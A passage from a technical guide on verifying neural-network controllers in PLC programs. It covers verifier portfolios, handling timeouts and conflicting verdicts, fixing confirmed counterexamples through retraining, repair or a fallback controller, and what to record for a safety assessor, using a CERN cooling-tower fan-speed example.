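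The default portfolio saved a third of the time on handwritten digits because its members had different strengths. Nnenum answered first on 90 per cent of the queries the portfolio solved, but on its own it left 141 unsolved, more than α,β-CROWN did. The number of solved queries barely changed, which agrees with the small gain König and colleagues found from running two CPU tools together.

Automatic tuning was not worth the effort. Spek allowed 24 hours to build each portfolio, and the tuned versions did worse than the default ones on two of the three sets. α,β-CROWN crashed in 30 per cent of trials with random settings. These figures are for 2023 versions of the tools, but an engineer with one small controller would still be better off keeping the default settings.

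Accepting the first answer is a poor rule for a safety case, because the portfolio is then only as trustworthy as whichever tool finishes first, and the other tools stop before they can return a conflicting answer. For a controller, the engineer should let at least two verifiers finish every query. On a network the size of CERN's, this should take only seconds.

The two tools should also share as little code as possible. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, so a fault in that library could cause errors in both. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN come from different groups and use different methods, which makes their agreement stronger evidence.

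### Timeouts and disagreements

After a timeout, changing the query usually helps more than waiting longer. In Spek's tests on handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN finished half of its queries within 9.4 seconds, but 4 per cent remained unsolved after five minutes. A query that has run for 30 times the typical duration may need hours or days more.

The engineer can first run a longer search for a counterexample, in case the property is false, and then halve each temperature range and verify the eight resulting boxes. If verification succeeds for seven, the remaining box covers an eighth of the original region, and the engineer can divide it again.

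Loosening the requirement can also show how far the network could fall short of it. If the verifier can't prove a minimum fan speed of 60 per cent but quickly proves 58, the network is either very close to the limit or slightly below it. The control engineer can then decide whether 58 per cent is acceptable. If it isn't, the original requirement remains unproved.

When one tool reports "holds" and another reports a violation, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports the violation. The engineer should replay its counterexample on the PLC program and also run it through the ONNX file:

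- If the ONNX file clearly violates the property, the proof was false. The engineer should repeat all of that tool's earlier proofs with another one.
- If the violation is smaller than the rounding margin, both tools may be right about slightly different arithmetic. The property needs a larger margin or a check on the PLC itself.
- If the counterexample fails in both places, the proof may still be correct, but a third tool should confirm it.

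When two tools disagree, it is worth checking that both read the same property before concluding that one is faulty. One may have used the VNN-LIB 1.0 file and the other the 2.0 version, or one may treat > as ≥.

An engineer can also test a verifier's bounds without a counterexample. ACT, one of the competition tools, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it calculated. Suppose a verifier reports that h1 in the two-neuron network never exceeds 0.8. The input x = 0.9 gives h1 = 0.9, which shows that the bound is wrong even if the property is true. The check catches only some errors, since ACT still gave ten incorrect results in 2026.

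### After a confirmed counterexample

When verification fails, the engineer first has to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong. In the workflow that Fink and colleagues describe, the engineer can go back to either. If the network is at fault, the engineer next tests all the readings around the counterexample to find out how far the fault extends. The engineer then has four main options.

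Retraining is a natural fit for a fault that covers a whole region. The engineer runs the predictive controller on the failing readings, adds its outputs to the training data and trains the network again. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite a method that repeats this cycle until the network is safe, and they want verification to be part of training. The cycle is not guaranteed to end. Removing one fault can introduce another, so the engineer has to check all the properties in every round.

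Repair changes the existing network or the code around it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also cite a repair method that does not reuse the training data, but they consider repair an open research topic with no clear procedure. Changing the code is often simpler. At CERN, where the fan-speed constraint failed, a single line limiting the speed to 60–100 per cent in ventilation mode would enforce the constraint for any ordinary number the network produced. But the underlying fault would remain. A network that outputs 40 per cent in ventilation mode is imitating the predictive controller badly, and the correct response might have been a different mode.

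Restricting the inputs works when the violations lie in a part of the range that the plant rarely reaches. The engineer removes that part from X and proves the property for the rest. The plant may still enter the excluded part, so something other than the network has to take over there.

That can be a fallback controller. At the cooling towers, the conventional controller already in use would be an obvious candidate. The following code combines the speed limit with a fallback:

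```
use_network := readings_in_verified_range
               AND net_speed > -0.1 AND net_speed < 1.1;
IF use_network THEN
    mode  := net_mode;
    speed := net_speed;
    IF mode = 0 THEN
        speed := LIMIT(MN := 0.6, IN := net_speed, MX := 1.0);
    END_IF;
ELSE
    mode  := fallback_mode;
    speed := fallback_speed;
END_IF;
```

Both comparisons in the first statement are false if the speed is "not a number", so the program uses the fallback. A model checker can verify this code with arbitrary values for `net_mode` and `net_speed`.

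The fallback controller must be able to keep the plant safe starting from any state in which it might take over, which is a closed-loop property. Readings that fluctuate around the edge of the verified range could also make the program switch between the network and the fallback every few cycles. Requiring the readings to stay inside the range for several minutes before the network resumes control would prevent this.

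### After retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so it invalidates every proof that depended on them. The engineer has to repeat the search, the network verification, the translation checks and any exhaustive test. Proofs that allowed the network to return any output, such as those about the bypass alarm's counter and the fallback code, remain valid as long as the surrounding program stays the same.

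Old counterexamples make a good first test for the new network. If it still fails on one of them, the engineer knows within seconds that the training did not fix the fault.

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can also compare the old and new networks directly. If the old network never ran the fan below 62 per cent in a certain region, and a verifier proves that the two networks' speeds differ by at most one percentage point there, the new network stays at 61 per cent or above. Besides α,β-CROWN, three tools produced such proofs on the competition's 50 queries for paired ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. Proving the original property again for the new network should usually be easier, because the verifier analyses only one network. The comparison is more useful for showing operators how much the controller's behaviour has changed.

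### What to record for an assessor

The record should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat each result. The table shows what to record for each property, using the fan-speed constraint from the CERN study as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input domain | Three temperatures in whole tenths of a degree, with 51, 41 and 131 values |
| Property in words | In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% |
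| Property as a formula | If m(x) = ventilation, then 0.6 ≤ v(x) ≤ 1 |
| Example states | Ventilation at 80% passes; ventilation at 40% fails |
| Files | Checksums of the PLC program, the ONNX file and the property file |
| Tools and settings | CBMC 5.10, network loops unwound 9 times and the PLC cycle twice; Z3 4.12.1 |
| Verdicts and times | PLCverif: violated, 2,469 s; Z3: violated, 1,049 s; nnenum: not expressible |
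| Replay | Violation reproduced in S7-PLCSIM Advanced |
| Unresolved | How far the violating region extends; whether a retrained network removes it |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the checksum no longer matches, and the assessor can see that the result applies to an earlier version.

For a property that holds, the record also needs the rounding margin, the evidence for the translation and the name of the second tool that confirmed the proof. For a timeout, it should list the time limit, the boxes already proved and the boxes still open. The engineer should then either exclude the open boxes from the network's permitted range or show that the fallback controller covers them.
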